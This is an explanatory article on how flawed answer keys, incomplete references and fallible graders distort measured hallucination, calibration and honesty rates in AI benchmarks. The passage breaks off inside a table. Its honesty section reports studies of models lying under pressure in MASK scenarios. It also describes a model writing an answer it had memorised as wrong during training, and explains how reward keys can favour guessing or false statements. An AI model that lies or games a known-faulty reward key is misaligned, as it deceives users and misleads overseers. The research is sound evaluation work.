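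Some answers marked wrong really are wrong. One question from Humanity's Last Exam required GPT-5.6-Sol to add three numbers. On all four attempts, it found the correct numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found wrong keys that the filter can't explain. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics and didn't reject any for being too easy for AI. They also added specific values to the problems so that nearly every answer was a number, which avoided the usual trouble with equivalent formulas. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, all but one of these failures turned out to be due to subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. With so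 few problems, each wrong key would have lowered its score by two percentage points.

That failure is debatable. The problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five AI systems solved it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". They also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and they widened the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had chosen.

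The specialists' mistakes came to light because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had matched a wrong key, the error would have gone unnoticed. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance when the answers are numerical and hard to guess. But it could happen if the key and the reply have a common origin, and some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

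## What happens to true claims that a fact-checker's sources do not contain?

A stored answer is enough to grade a question about when a town was founded, but not a prompt like "Tell me a bio of Hibo Wardere", because two accurate biographies of the same person may share only a few facts. Evaluations of long answers therefore check each claim against a large body of text, such as Wikipedia or the web. Many of these evaluations count a true claim as an error if that text doesn't contain it.

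### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for these checks. The automatic version of their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search step finds the five passages on the person's Wikipedia page that are closest to each fact.
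3. A second language model reads the passages and decides whether the fact is true or false.
4. The score is the share of facts judged true, averaged over all the answers in which the model didn't decline.

Min and colleagues first had people check biographies that three AI systems wrote about 183 people. ChatGPT's biographies contained 35 facts on average, and it scored 58%. A fact lowered the score whether Wikipedia contradicted it or just didn't mention it. Facts unrelated to the person also lowered it.

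SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which followed in 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into facts, drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest. For each remaining fact, a language model writes five search queries one at a time, using earlier results to choose the next query, and then decides whether the results support the fact. Critics cited in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) argue that dropping irrelevant facts also removes many claims that could have been checked.

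### One memoir, several verdicts

To see how much Wikipedia leaves out, Min and colleagues took 30 facts that ChatGPT had stated about little-known people and that Wikipedia didn't support. They then searched the whole web and found that three of the 30 were true. One was that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, had published a memoir titled "Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today". They found no mention of it in Wikipedia, but Google Books listed it. The verdict on this claim depends on the source and the labels:

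| Source and labels | Verdict | Counted as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, two labels (FActScore) | Not supported | Yes |
| Wikipedia, with a third label for missing evidence | Insufficient evidence | Depends on the formula |
| Google search results (SAFE) | Supported, if a result shows the title | No |
| Google Books | Supported | No |

The date matters as well. Wikipedia now mentions the memoir, so a model that made the same claim today would get credit for it.

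Three of the 30 sampled rejected facts were true, but the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of true facts that are rejected, can be much higher. ChatGPT scored 80% on the best-known people and only 16% on the most obscure. If a tenth of the other 84% were true, Wikipedia would lack 8.4 of every 24.4 true facts about the most obscure people, making *f* about 34%. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the 84% includes some irrelevant facts. It is also very uncertain, because a sample of 30 is consistent with anywhere from 2% to 27% of rejected facts being true.

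Searching the web doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE reads only the short snippets on Google's results page. In one example, SAFE rejected a correct claim about leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, because the snippets showed only that the cited article was a general review. The article's full text supported the claim. Snippets can also lead SAFE to accept false claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE accepted a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after repetitive and misleading search results.

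Splitting an answer into claims can hide errors too. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines paragraphs that mix up people who share a name. One paragraph, about Dick Hanley, scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supported each fact separately, though the paragraph as a whole was misleading.

### What one label for two problems hides

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show how much a measured hallucination rate depends on separating refuted claims from unsupported ones. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a random sample of 1,000 and compared them with Wikipedia, which covered 567 of the subjects. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and had too little evidence on 30.5%. Counting every claim that Wikipedia did not support as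 a hallucination would give a rate of about 32%, while counting only refuted claims would give 1.2%.

The gap was wider for obscure subjects. The project started from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links outwards. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 94% one link away to 56% six links away. Wikipedia refuted no more than 2% of claims at any distance, but the share without enough evidence rose from 4% to 43%.

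The evidence doesn't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model "is not asserting more falsehoods at depth". A model can invent a detail about an obscure person without contradicting anything in print, so we would expect a low refuted rate whether the extra claims are true or made up. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported facts and found that 27 had no support anywhere on the web, although those facts came from a much older model. The refuted label was also unreliable. When a person reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, only 24 of the claims turned out to be refuted, so at least nine of the checker's 33 refutations were wrong.

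Saeed and Razniewski also checked one set of articles, on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited topics, against two references. The share of claims without enough evidence was 13.3% when the reference was Wikipedia and 23.0% when it was a few pages per topic from 133 selected websites. A larger pool of sources can thus support fewer claims if the search retrieves only a small part of it. The choice of reference also affected how LLMpedia compared with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. LLMpedia led in supported claims by 6.9 points against Wikipedia and 2.9 points against the websites.

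Some evaluations sort claims into three categories but score two of them the same way. *It's All Training* (2026), which uses a version of FActScore to test small models, labels each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but its score is the share of all claims that are supported, so an inconclusive claim lowers the score as much as a contradicted one. Instructions to the grader can also merge the two categories. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, wording that defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" led GPT-5.4 to flag 99% of answers.

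Even people need judgement to choose between the two labels. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that annotators had marked as not supported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. They counted another seven as contradictions only because a page left out something it should have included if the claim were true. These seven included the claims that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions, and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. A missing film credit is fair evidence, since film pages usually list their cast, but few biographies record every donation.

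### 606 flags in a cardiology audit

An evaluation that flags only refuted claims should avoid most of these false alarms. Masimov and colleagues used such a checker in their cardiology study, but only about half of its flags were real hallucinations. Their audit explains why the rest were wrong.

The study used 160 questions, 100 of them about individual patients, drawn from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each answer into claims, compared each general medical claim with the five closest guideline passages, and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the cycle repeated up to three times.

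The checker ran with four retrieval settings. One divided the guidelines into large chunks and the other three into smaller ones. Of those three, one searched all the guidelines, one searched only the relevant guideline, and one only the relevant section. With three runs of each setting, the study covered 1,920 answer checks. In the first pass, before any rewriting, the checker flagged claims 606 times. Masimov and colleagues audited every flag by hand:

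| What the audit found | Flags | Share | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% | The answer |
| The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% | The grader |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% | The reference, and partly the grader |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% | The choice of reference |

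The reference failed most clearly on the 50 claims from other sources, which were true but which it didn't cover. The grader also erred, because it was instructed to mark a claim unverifiable if the passages couldn't settle it.

Whether the 37 version mismatches count as hallucinations depends on what the reference should represent. The general instructions to GPT-5.4 specified the society's guidelines but no edition, so an answer based on an older edition isn't invented. But a doctor needs the current advice. Counting these claims as hallucinations would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 53%.

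Grader error alone caused 235 of the 322 flags that weren't hallucinations (73%), so a more complete reference would not have prevented them. Better retrieval helped a little. Real hallucinations made up 63 of 141 flags (45%) when the checker used large chunks, and 78 of 154 (51%) when it searched only the relevant section.

A stronger grader may not help much either. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages, and it confirmed 82% of the real hallucinations but also 113 of the 235 flags the audit had attributed to grader error. Both models may have made the same mistakes, or the audit may sometimes have been wrong. A practising internist confirmed the claims the audit had classed as hallucinations, but the study doesn't describe a similar check of the other 235. If all 113 were real hallucinations, 66% of the flags would be correct.

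Most of the real hallucinations were close to what the guideline says. Of 59 distinct ones, 25 had a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold, and 14 had the wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

### What the same checker accepted

To estimate how many errors had been missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were false, or about 452 of 14,274. Yet a single run detected only 35.6% to 41.2% of the known hallucinations, depending on the retrieval setting.

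These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The first is a share of accepted claims, nearly all of which are true. The second is a share of hallucinations, which are rare. Combining the audit with the internist's estimate shows how both can hold:

| | Flagged | Accepted (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 284 | 452 |
| Other claims | 322 | 13,822 |

In the "Accepted" column, 452 of 14,274 claims (3.2%) are false. In the "False claims" row, the checker caught 284 of 736 (39%). The 39% figure is very uncertain because the internist's review is compatible with anything from 0.7% to 6.7% of accepted claims being false. The checker could have caught anywhere from 23% to 75% of the false claims.

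The study's own figure of 35.6% to 41.2% is instead the share of the 59 distinct hallucinations that a single run flagged, so it leaves out any that no run flagged. It may also understate how well the checker detects errors, because each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, and some of those answers may not have repeated the error. Three runs combined caught 71% to 80% of the 59.

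By these estimates, the checker flagged 4.1% of the claims it marked supported or refuted, and about 4.9% of those claims were false. Half its flags were wrong, but its overall rate was close to the true rate because the false alarms roughly offset the misses.

Wrong flags do more harm when a model acts on them. After correction, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the checker refuted, and 49 of these were actual errors. The correction step had introduced 17 of the 49 (35%). In the audit, 15 distinct claims were correct at first, but the checker wrongly flagged them and GPT-5.4 made them false when it tried to fix them.

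Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors the checker still flagged at the end. The checker also accepted an estimated 452 false claims in the first pass, about one for every four answers. Because it did not flag these claims, the correction step did not target them.

### When the document is the only standard

Tests of summaries often measure faithfulness to the source document, so by design they count a true statement as a hallucination if the document does not contain it. The closed-world assumption is sound here because the tests measure whether a statement comes from the document, and the document is complete evidence of its own contents. A grader can still wrongly flag a faithful statement by overlooking the sentence that supports it, but that error does not come from an incomplete source.

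This rule is appropriate when the reader needs to know what a particular document contains. If a summary of a witness statement adds the correct time of sunset, a lawyer may wrongly believe that the witness mentioned it. The same applies to contracts and medical records. The rule makes less sense when the reader has also asked for background. In either case, the resulting rate is not an estimate of how many statements are false.

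Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a benchmark for summaries, separate some of these cases. Their annotators marked a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination at all. The rest were "unwanted". Each summary took the worst label of anything in it. The table shows four of the ten models:

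| Model | Unwanted only | Adding questionable | Adding benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B tie at 83.6% if every addition counts as a hallucination, but Claude's rate is 21 points lower if only unwanted hallucinations count. Claude added far more material that readers would accept, which a strict faithfulness rule counts the same as Qwen's harmful errors. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo also change order, though the gap between them is too small to mean much. The percentages imply 61 summaries per model, so one summary changes a model's rate by 1.6 points.

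All these rates are unusually high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The middle categories are also partly subjective. Annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were consistent or unwanted, but much less on which were questionable or benign.

### Real references that look invented

Language models sometimes invent references to papers or court cases. A common way to detect this is to look up each reference in an index of publications, but a real paper can be missing from the index, or the search can fail to find it.

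İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, measured this by re-examining his own work. In January 2026 he had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, which he took as a sign of widespread fabrication. In November he checked the same papers again, reading the references from the authors' source files instead of PDFs. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

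The original audit flagged 939 citations, all of them false alarms, and missed all 13 fabricated references. Software confirmed 652 of the flagged citations as real works. Another 208 matched no reference at all and were probably fragments of tables, captions or broken lines. In many cases, the first program had treated the text after a paper's identifier as part of the identifier, so the lookup failed. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, three of which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

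Most of the original false alarms came from extraction, but the second audit shows the effect of incomplete indexes. After two rounds of automatic searching, 138 references were still marked "not found". İlter judged that seven were fabricated, 13 were real works missing from the indexes he had searched, 43 were real works that the search had failed to match, and 57 were items such as blog posts and technical reports. Treating every "not found" reference as fabricated would therefore have been wrong about 95% of the time. İlter made these judgements with help from Claude, and no second person checked them.

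An index can also make a fabricated reference look real. One survey cited a paper called Self-Refine with its correct identifier but invented authors and extra words in the title. A program that checks only whether the identifier exists would accept the reference.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, handles missing entries more cautiously. A failed lookup only flags a reference for review. Two reviewers then search by hand, and they call the reference hallucinated only if they find no matching publication and can prove that some of its details are invented. This keeps false alarms low but may miss fabrications that nobody can prove. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that labels a reference "likely hallucinated" if its closest match in one index, Semantic Scholar, scores below 60 out of 100. The main test measured how many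 known fabrications the tool caught, so it can't show how often the tool would mislabel real papers that are missing from the index. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists real but unindexed papers among the limitations of two recent large-scale studies of fabricated references.

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, gives models 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions, and instructs them to cite their sources. For questions outside programming, a grader extracts claims with their citations and runs up to five rounds of web searches. Unlike SAFE, it can open full web pages and PDFs. It first checks whether the reference exists and matches the citation exactly, and then whether the source fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

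Under its instructions for legal cases, the grader fails a reference that it can't find, that is too ambiguous to identify, or that has any wrong detail. But if a website blocks access, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination. In one example, the grader found the text of a real court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, but rejected the citation because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. A human reviewer confirmed that the citation was correct. Fan and colleagues found that the most common reason for wrong verdicts on legal references was too little evidence from the web search.

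In a sample of 100 legal claims, the reviewer agreed with the grader on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts. Many of the content disagreements were about how closely a paraphrase must follow its source. On research questions, the grader agreed with two human annotators on 88% of content verdicts, compared with 82% for SAFE. Missing full text caused half of the cases that the grader got right and SAFE got wrong.

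Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% on HalluHard without web search and 30% with it. These rates include true statements whose citations have a wrong page number or whose sources support only part of the claim. On research questions, web search reduced Opus's rate of failed references from 39% to 7%. The grader disagreed with the human annotators on 3% of research references, which is small compared with the 39% failure rate but almost half the size of the 7% rate.

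For programming questions, Fan and colleagues stopped checking claims one at a time and had the grader read the whole answer instead. A model may define a function in one part of its answer and use it in another. A web search won't find that function, but the grader can find its definition elsewhere in the answer.

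## What does a faulty reference do to measures of honesty?

Judging whether a statement is honest, rather than just true, requires facts about the model as well as the world: what the model believed, how sure it was, and whether it knew enough to answer. Answer keys don't contain these facts about the model, so researchers infer them from its behaviour, often with the help of the key. For example, if a model confidently gives an answer that doesn't match the key, they may conclude that it should have abstained. That conclusion is wrong if the answer was correct and the key was mistaken.

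### Counting only the questions a model didn't get right

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 hard questions in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grading resembles SimpleQA's, with an extra grade for partially correct answers, and the hallucination rate is:

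incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is meant to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so its denominator excludes correct answers. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26% because it usually declined to answer when it didn't know.

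Leaving out partially correct answers, the rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. Here are two models that each answer 1,000 questions, graded first with a perfect key and then with one that rejects 5% of right answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong | 100 | 267 |
| Abstentions | 200 | 533 |
| Rate with a perfect key | 33.3% | 33.4% |
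| Right answers marked wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Rate with the faulty key | 40.3% | 34.2% |

Both models guess about a third of the time when they don't know the answer, but the faulty key makes model A look clearly worse. This is because A has more right answers that the key can wrongly reject, and fewer wrong answers and abstentions. The key adds 35 wrongly rejected answers to A's 300 wrong answers and abstentions, but only 10 to B's 800.

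The same key can reverse a ranking. A model with 900 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 75 abstentions has a true rate of 25%, well below model B's. If the key marks 45 of the model's right answers wrong, its measured rate rises to 48%. When a rate covers all of a model's statements, a shared false-alarm rate shrinks the gap between two models but keeps them in order. The order can change here because the denominator leaves out the right answers.

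At the accuracies that Jackson and colleagues measured in 2025, the effect would have been small. Rejecting a further 5% of right answers would have raised Grok 4's hallucination rate from 64% to about 65%. Their main score, the Omniscience Index, is more sensitive. It is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so rejecting a right answer lowers the first and raises the second. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, and rejecting 5% of its right answers would have cut its index to 1.2. The paper doesn't estimate how many stored answers are wrong.

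A partially correct answer adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. If the grader had marked model A's 35 answers partially correct instead of wrong, A's rate would have fallen to 29.9%. The grading instructions could support either grade. They mark "1.5" incorrect when the key has the software version "1.5.0", even though they describe the answer as "correct but incomplete". They mark a profit of "28.1 million" partially correct when the key has 28, because the answer is more detailed than the question requires.

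A more accurate model can also have a higher hallucination rate for reasons unrelated to the answer key. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but slightly more prone to hallucinate facts. A faulty key could produce that pattern, but so could a greater willingness to guess. Anthropic also found cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, so guessing is at least part of the explanation.

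### When the right reply is an objection

Some questions have no correct answer because they are ambiguous or lack a necessary fact. The best reply points out the problem, but many evaluations treat that reply as a failure to answer. AA-Omniscience counts a request for more context as "not attempted". That grade is better for a model's hallucination rate than a wrong guess, but a model that identifies a flaw in the question gets the same grade as one that lacks the knowledge to answer.

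*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, is stricter. In one test, the researchers removed the images from questions that had them. In a small fraction of replies, models, mostly GPT-5 models, left the answer blank and explained in Japanese that the figure was missing. The researchers scored these replies as incorrect to keep the denominator fixed, so that models could not raise their accuracy by skipping hard questions. That makes sense for an exam score, but using the same scores to judge honesty would penalise models for truthfully saying that the figure was missing.

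*Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics problems, rewards such objections. It includes some submissions that reviewers rejected as flawed, to test whether models notice. A model gets credit only if it says that the problem is underspecified or has no well-defined answer as written. A specific answer is marked wrong, and so is a refusal that ignores the mathematics. This scoring works only if the reviewers were right to reject the problem. If they overlooked a valid solution, a model that finds it will be marked wrong. Some questions from Humanity's Last Exam remain uncertain even after expert review, so nobody can yet say whether an objection to them would be correct.

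A model that doesn't ask for clarification usually answers as if the question were complete. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave models questions that omitted the context they referred to. Some replies asked what was meant. Of the 471 that attempted an answer, only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Of all the attempted answers, 52% were wrong.

### Confidence that looks misplaced

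Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 950 are right. If the answer key rejects a tenth of the right answers, only 855 count as right, and the model appears overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. A model that was right as often but claimed 85.5% confidence would look perfectly calibrated, although it would be underconfident.

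The distortion depends on the type of question. On an open question, a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key by chance. On a true-or-false question, a wrong key rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one:

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Apparent accuracy, open questions (a tenth of right answers rejected) | Apparent accuracy, true-or-false questions (a tenth of stored answers wrong) |
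|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 86% |
| 80% | 72% | 74% |
| 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |

In both cases, apparent overconfidence is greatest where the model is most confident and most often right. When Zhai and colleagues revised flawed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, more than half of GPT-5.2's apparent overconfidence on them disappeared, though a large gap between its confidence and accuracy remained.

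Collecting more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the same share of the answers will be marked wrong. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that taking a majority vote among fallible annotators doesn't necessarily solve it either. They also tested what happens when developers recalibrate a model by adjusting its stated probabilities to match faulty labels. They used simple yes-or-no predictors trained on data about subjects such as income and mortgages, and flipped some labels at random to simulate annotators' mistakes. Across four datasets and three recalibration methods, true calibration got worse in 11 of 12 cases. On the mortgage data, one method raised the expected calibration error from 6.4% to 15.3%.

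In another test, they used labels that people had given to photographs of animals and vehicles. Adjusting a model to these labels reduced its apparent calibration error from 2.8% to 0.45%, but its error against the original reference labels rose. A developer with only the people's labels would have thought the model had improved.

Faulty labels in training can have the opposite effect from faulty labels in testing. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a model to choose among fixed options, using both clean labels and deliberately corrupted ones. With clean labels, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6.6 points. With 10% of the labels wrong, its confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy, and with 20% wrong, it was 12.3 points below. The expected calibration error only fell from 7.0% to 6.4% at the 10% level, because it measures the size of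 the gap but not its direction. The researchers ran each noise level only once. They also set the model's final confidence using labels from the same corrupted file, so they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from the training itself.

Models also express confidence through wording, and a faulty key distorts measures of this less. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably", compared with 89% of right answers. If a key had rejected a tenth of the right answers, the share of apparent errors without a hedge would have risen only from 75% to 77%, because right and wrong answers are worded similarly.

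### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants others to accept as true. *The MASK Benchmark* tests for lies with 1,500 scenarios, most of which rest on a fact that people can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The usual procedure is:

1. The model responds to a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
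2. Without that pressure, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions test whether the belief is consistent.
3. A language model reads each response and records which answer it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, it records a lie.

An answer key can't do this job alone:

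| Model's belief | Statement under pressure | Verdict using only the key | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 5% | False | Lie |
| 5% | 5% | False | Honest, but inaccurate |
| 5% | 11.4% | True | Lie |
| No consistent belief | 5% | False | Not counted as a lie |

MASK uses the true figure only to calculate a separate accuracy score, so an error in the answer key doesn't change the lie rate. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more often (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). Using accuracy to measure honesty would have made those models look more honest.

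But the model's belief is now part of the reference, and it can be missing or wrong too. MASK's honesty score is the share of all scenarios in which a model does not lie, including those where it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate, 13.1%, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of scenarios. In the other 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of scenarios and was explicitly honest in 47.6%. Among scenarios where the model either lied or was explicitly honest, Llama lied 49% of the time and Claude 36%. The link between model size and lying weakened but did not disappear when the researchers excluded cases with no consistent belief.

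The language model that reads the responses also makes mistakes, and each verdict depends on several readings. If it reads each response correctly 96% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all four responses (one statement and three answers about belief) correctly 85% of the time. In a check of 150 examples, MASK's verdicts agreed with manual ones 86.4% of the time. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which rebuilt the procedure with a different grader, found that small errors and abstentions accumulated across the steps. On scenarios about well-known facts, the rebuilt version had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.98 when the same grader gave a single overall score. These results may reflect that grader more than MASK's own.

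Even a perfect reading of a model's belief, if taken in another context, can misrepresent what the model believed when it made the statement. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when told that it could stop role-playing, and the researchers think the instructions had changed what it believed about itself. If so, the claim was false but honest, although it would have looked like a lie when compared with Gemini's answer to a neutral question asked without those instructions.

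MASK has a different weakness: models may treat its scenarios as fiction. In one, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and unblinking gaze before assuring him that the documents were safe. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. MASK's creators tried to avoid obvious role-play and claims of new evidence that might change a model's beliefs. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o could usually tell that its statement was false, but it could also have done so if it had treated the scenario as fiction.

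MASK can also miss lies because it checks only one fact per scenario. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a model answers questions from visitors to a church that has rodents. When asked whether the staff know of any rodents, the model says yes. MASK labels the reply honest because that answer matches the fact being checked, but the model also claims, without any basis, that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. A second AI grader that read whole conversations often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest.

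Smith and colleagues think these errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, than for labelling individual replies. That is reasonable if the errors affect all models about equally, but they may affect models that write longer replies more, since those models have more chances to invent details that MASK doesn't check.

### A biography checked by its subject

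In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided the problem of incomplete sources by asking models about himself. He gave each one the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors. He is a software researcher, not a celebrity, so a fact-checker with only public sources would have to leave many claims about him as unsupported, while Monperrus can reject the false ones from his own knowledge. For example, Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, and he knew that it wasn't one. Other models gave the wrong birth year or credited him with software that his former students had written.

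Monperrus's results table lists 33 models, 13 of which made no errors. This is weak evidence that those 13 are reliable, because each model wrote only one biography of one person. Even 20 correct claims in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%, if errors are independent. The benchmark also counts errors without dividing by the number of claims, although the longest response was eight times as long as the shortest. The shortest, from GPT-5-nano, was one of the 13 with no errors. Qwen3-235B said that there was no widely known person of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true but which contains no biographical information.

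No second person checked his judgements, although some, such as the year of his doctorate, could be checked against records. He knows whether a claim about his life is true, but he can't know whether the model believed it, so his benchmark measures fabrication rather than lying.

When he tried to automate the grading, the reference was incomplete again. He gave language models a list of all the errors he had found and asked them to spot those errors in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro did this well, with an F1 of 0.93. But a grader that works from such a list misses any invented claim that isn't on it. If a new model claimed that Monperrus played the cello, only Monperrus could say whether it was true.

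### Training on a faulty key

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that match an answer key. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why this can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Their proof concerns which answers the grader will accept, whether or not they are true, so it also holds for a faulty key.

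"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If the answer key is perfect, a model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If the key rejects a tenth of right answers, the model's chance of being marked right falls to 72%, and answering loses it 0.12 points on average. It would need to be more than 83% sure for answering to be worthwhile, so the faulty key rewards too much caution.

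If the key's errors are unpredictable, neither scheme gives a model a reason to say something it believes is false, because its best guess at the truth is still its best guess at the key. That changes when the model can predict the errors. Suppose it is 95% sure that Mestizos are Mexico's largest ethnic group but has learned that the key lists "K'iche'". Answering "K'iche'" then earns the point. Errors that come from common misconceptions or outdated facts are predictable, and a model that meets the same question many times in training can memorise the wrong answer. The reward then favours saying something the model doesn't believe, which is what MASK is designed to detect.

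It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video by Claudius Papirus about one of Anthropic's models, describes a mathematics problem for which the model had received a wrong answer in training. The model twice worked out the correct answer, 24, but wrote 48, while its reasoning showed that it knew something was wrong. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The model appears to have learned to give the wrong answer without coming to believe it, but it had trained on this problem, so the example doesn't show whether the habit carries over to new questions.

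## Do reported gains in reducing or detecting hallucination survive better labels?

Researchers also use hallucination rates to judge remedies. They run the same model with and without a change and count a lower rate as progress. If the labels are wrong equally often for both versions, the better one still comes out ahead. But a remedy changes what the model writes, which can change how many of its statements an evaluation checks and how many it mislabels.

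### Halving the rate without changing the model

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe the same 400 COCO photographs under three limits on length:

| Token limit | Average words | Captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRₛ) | Object mentions that are hallucinated (CHAIRᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 84 | 51.3% | 17.9% |
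| 80 | 61 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 64 | 50 | 28.0% | 10.7% |

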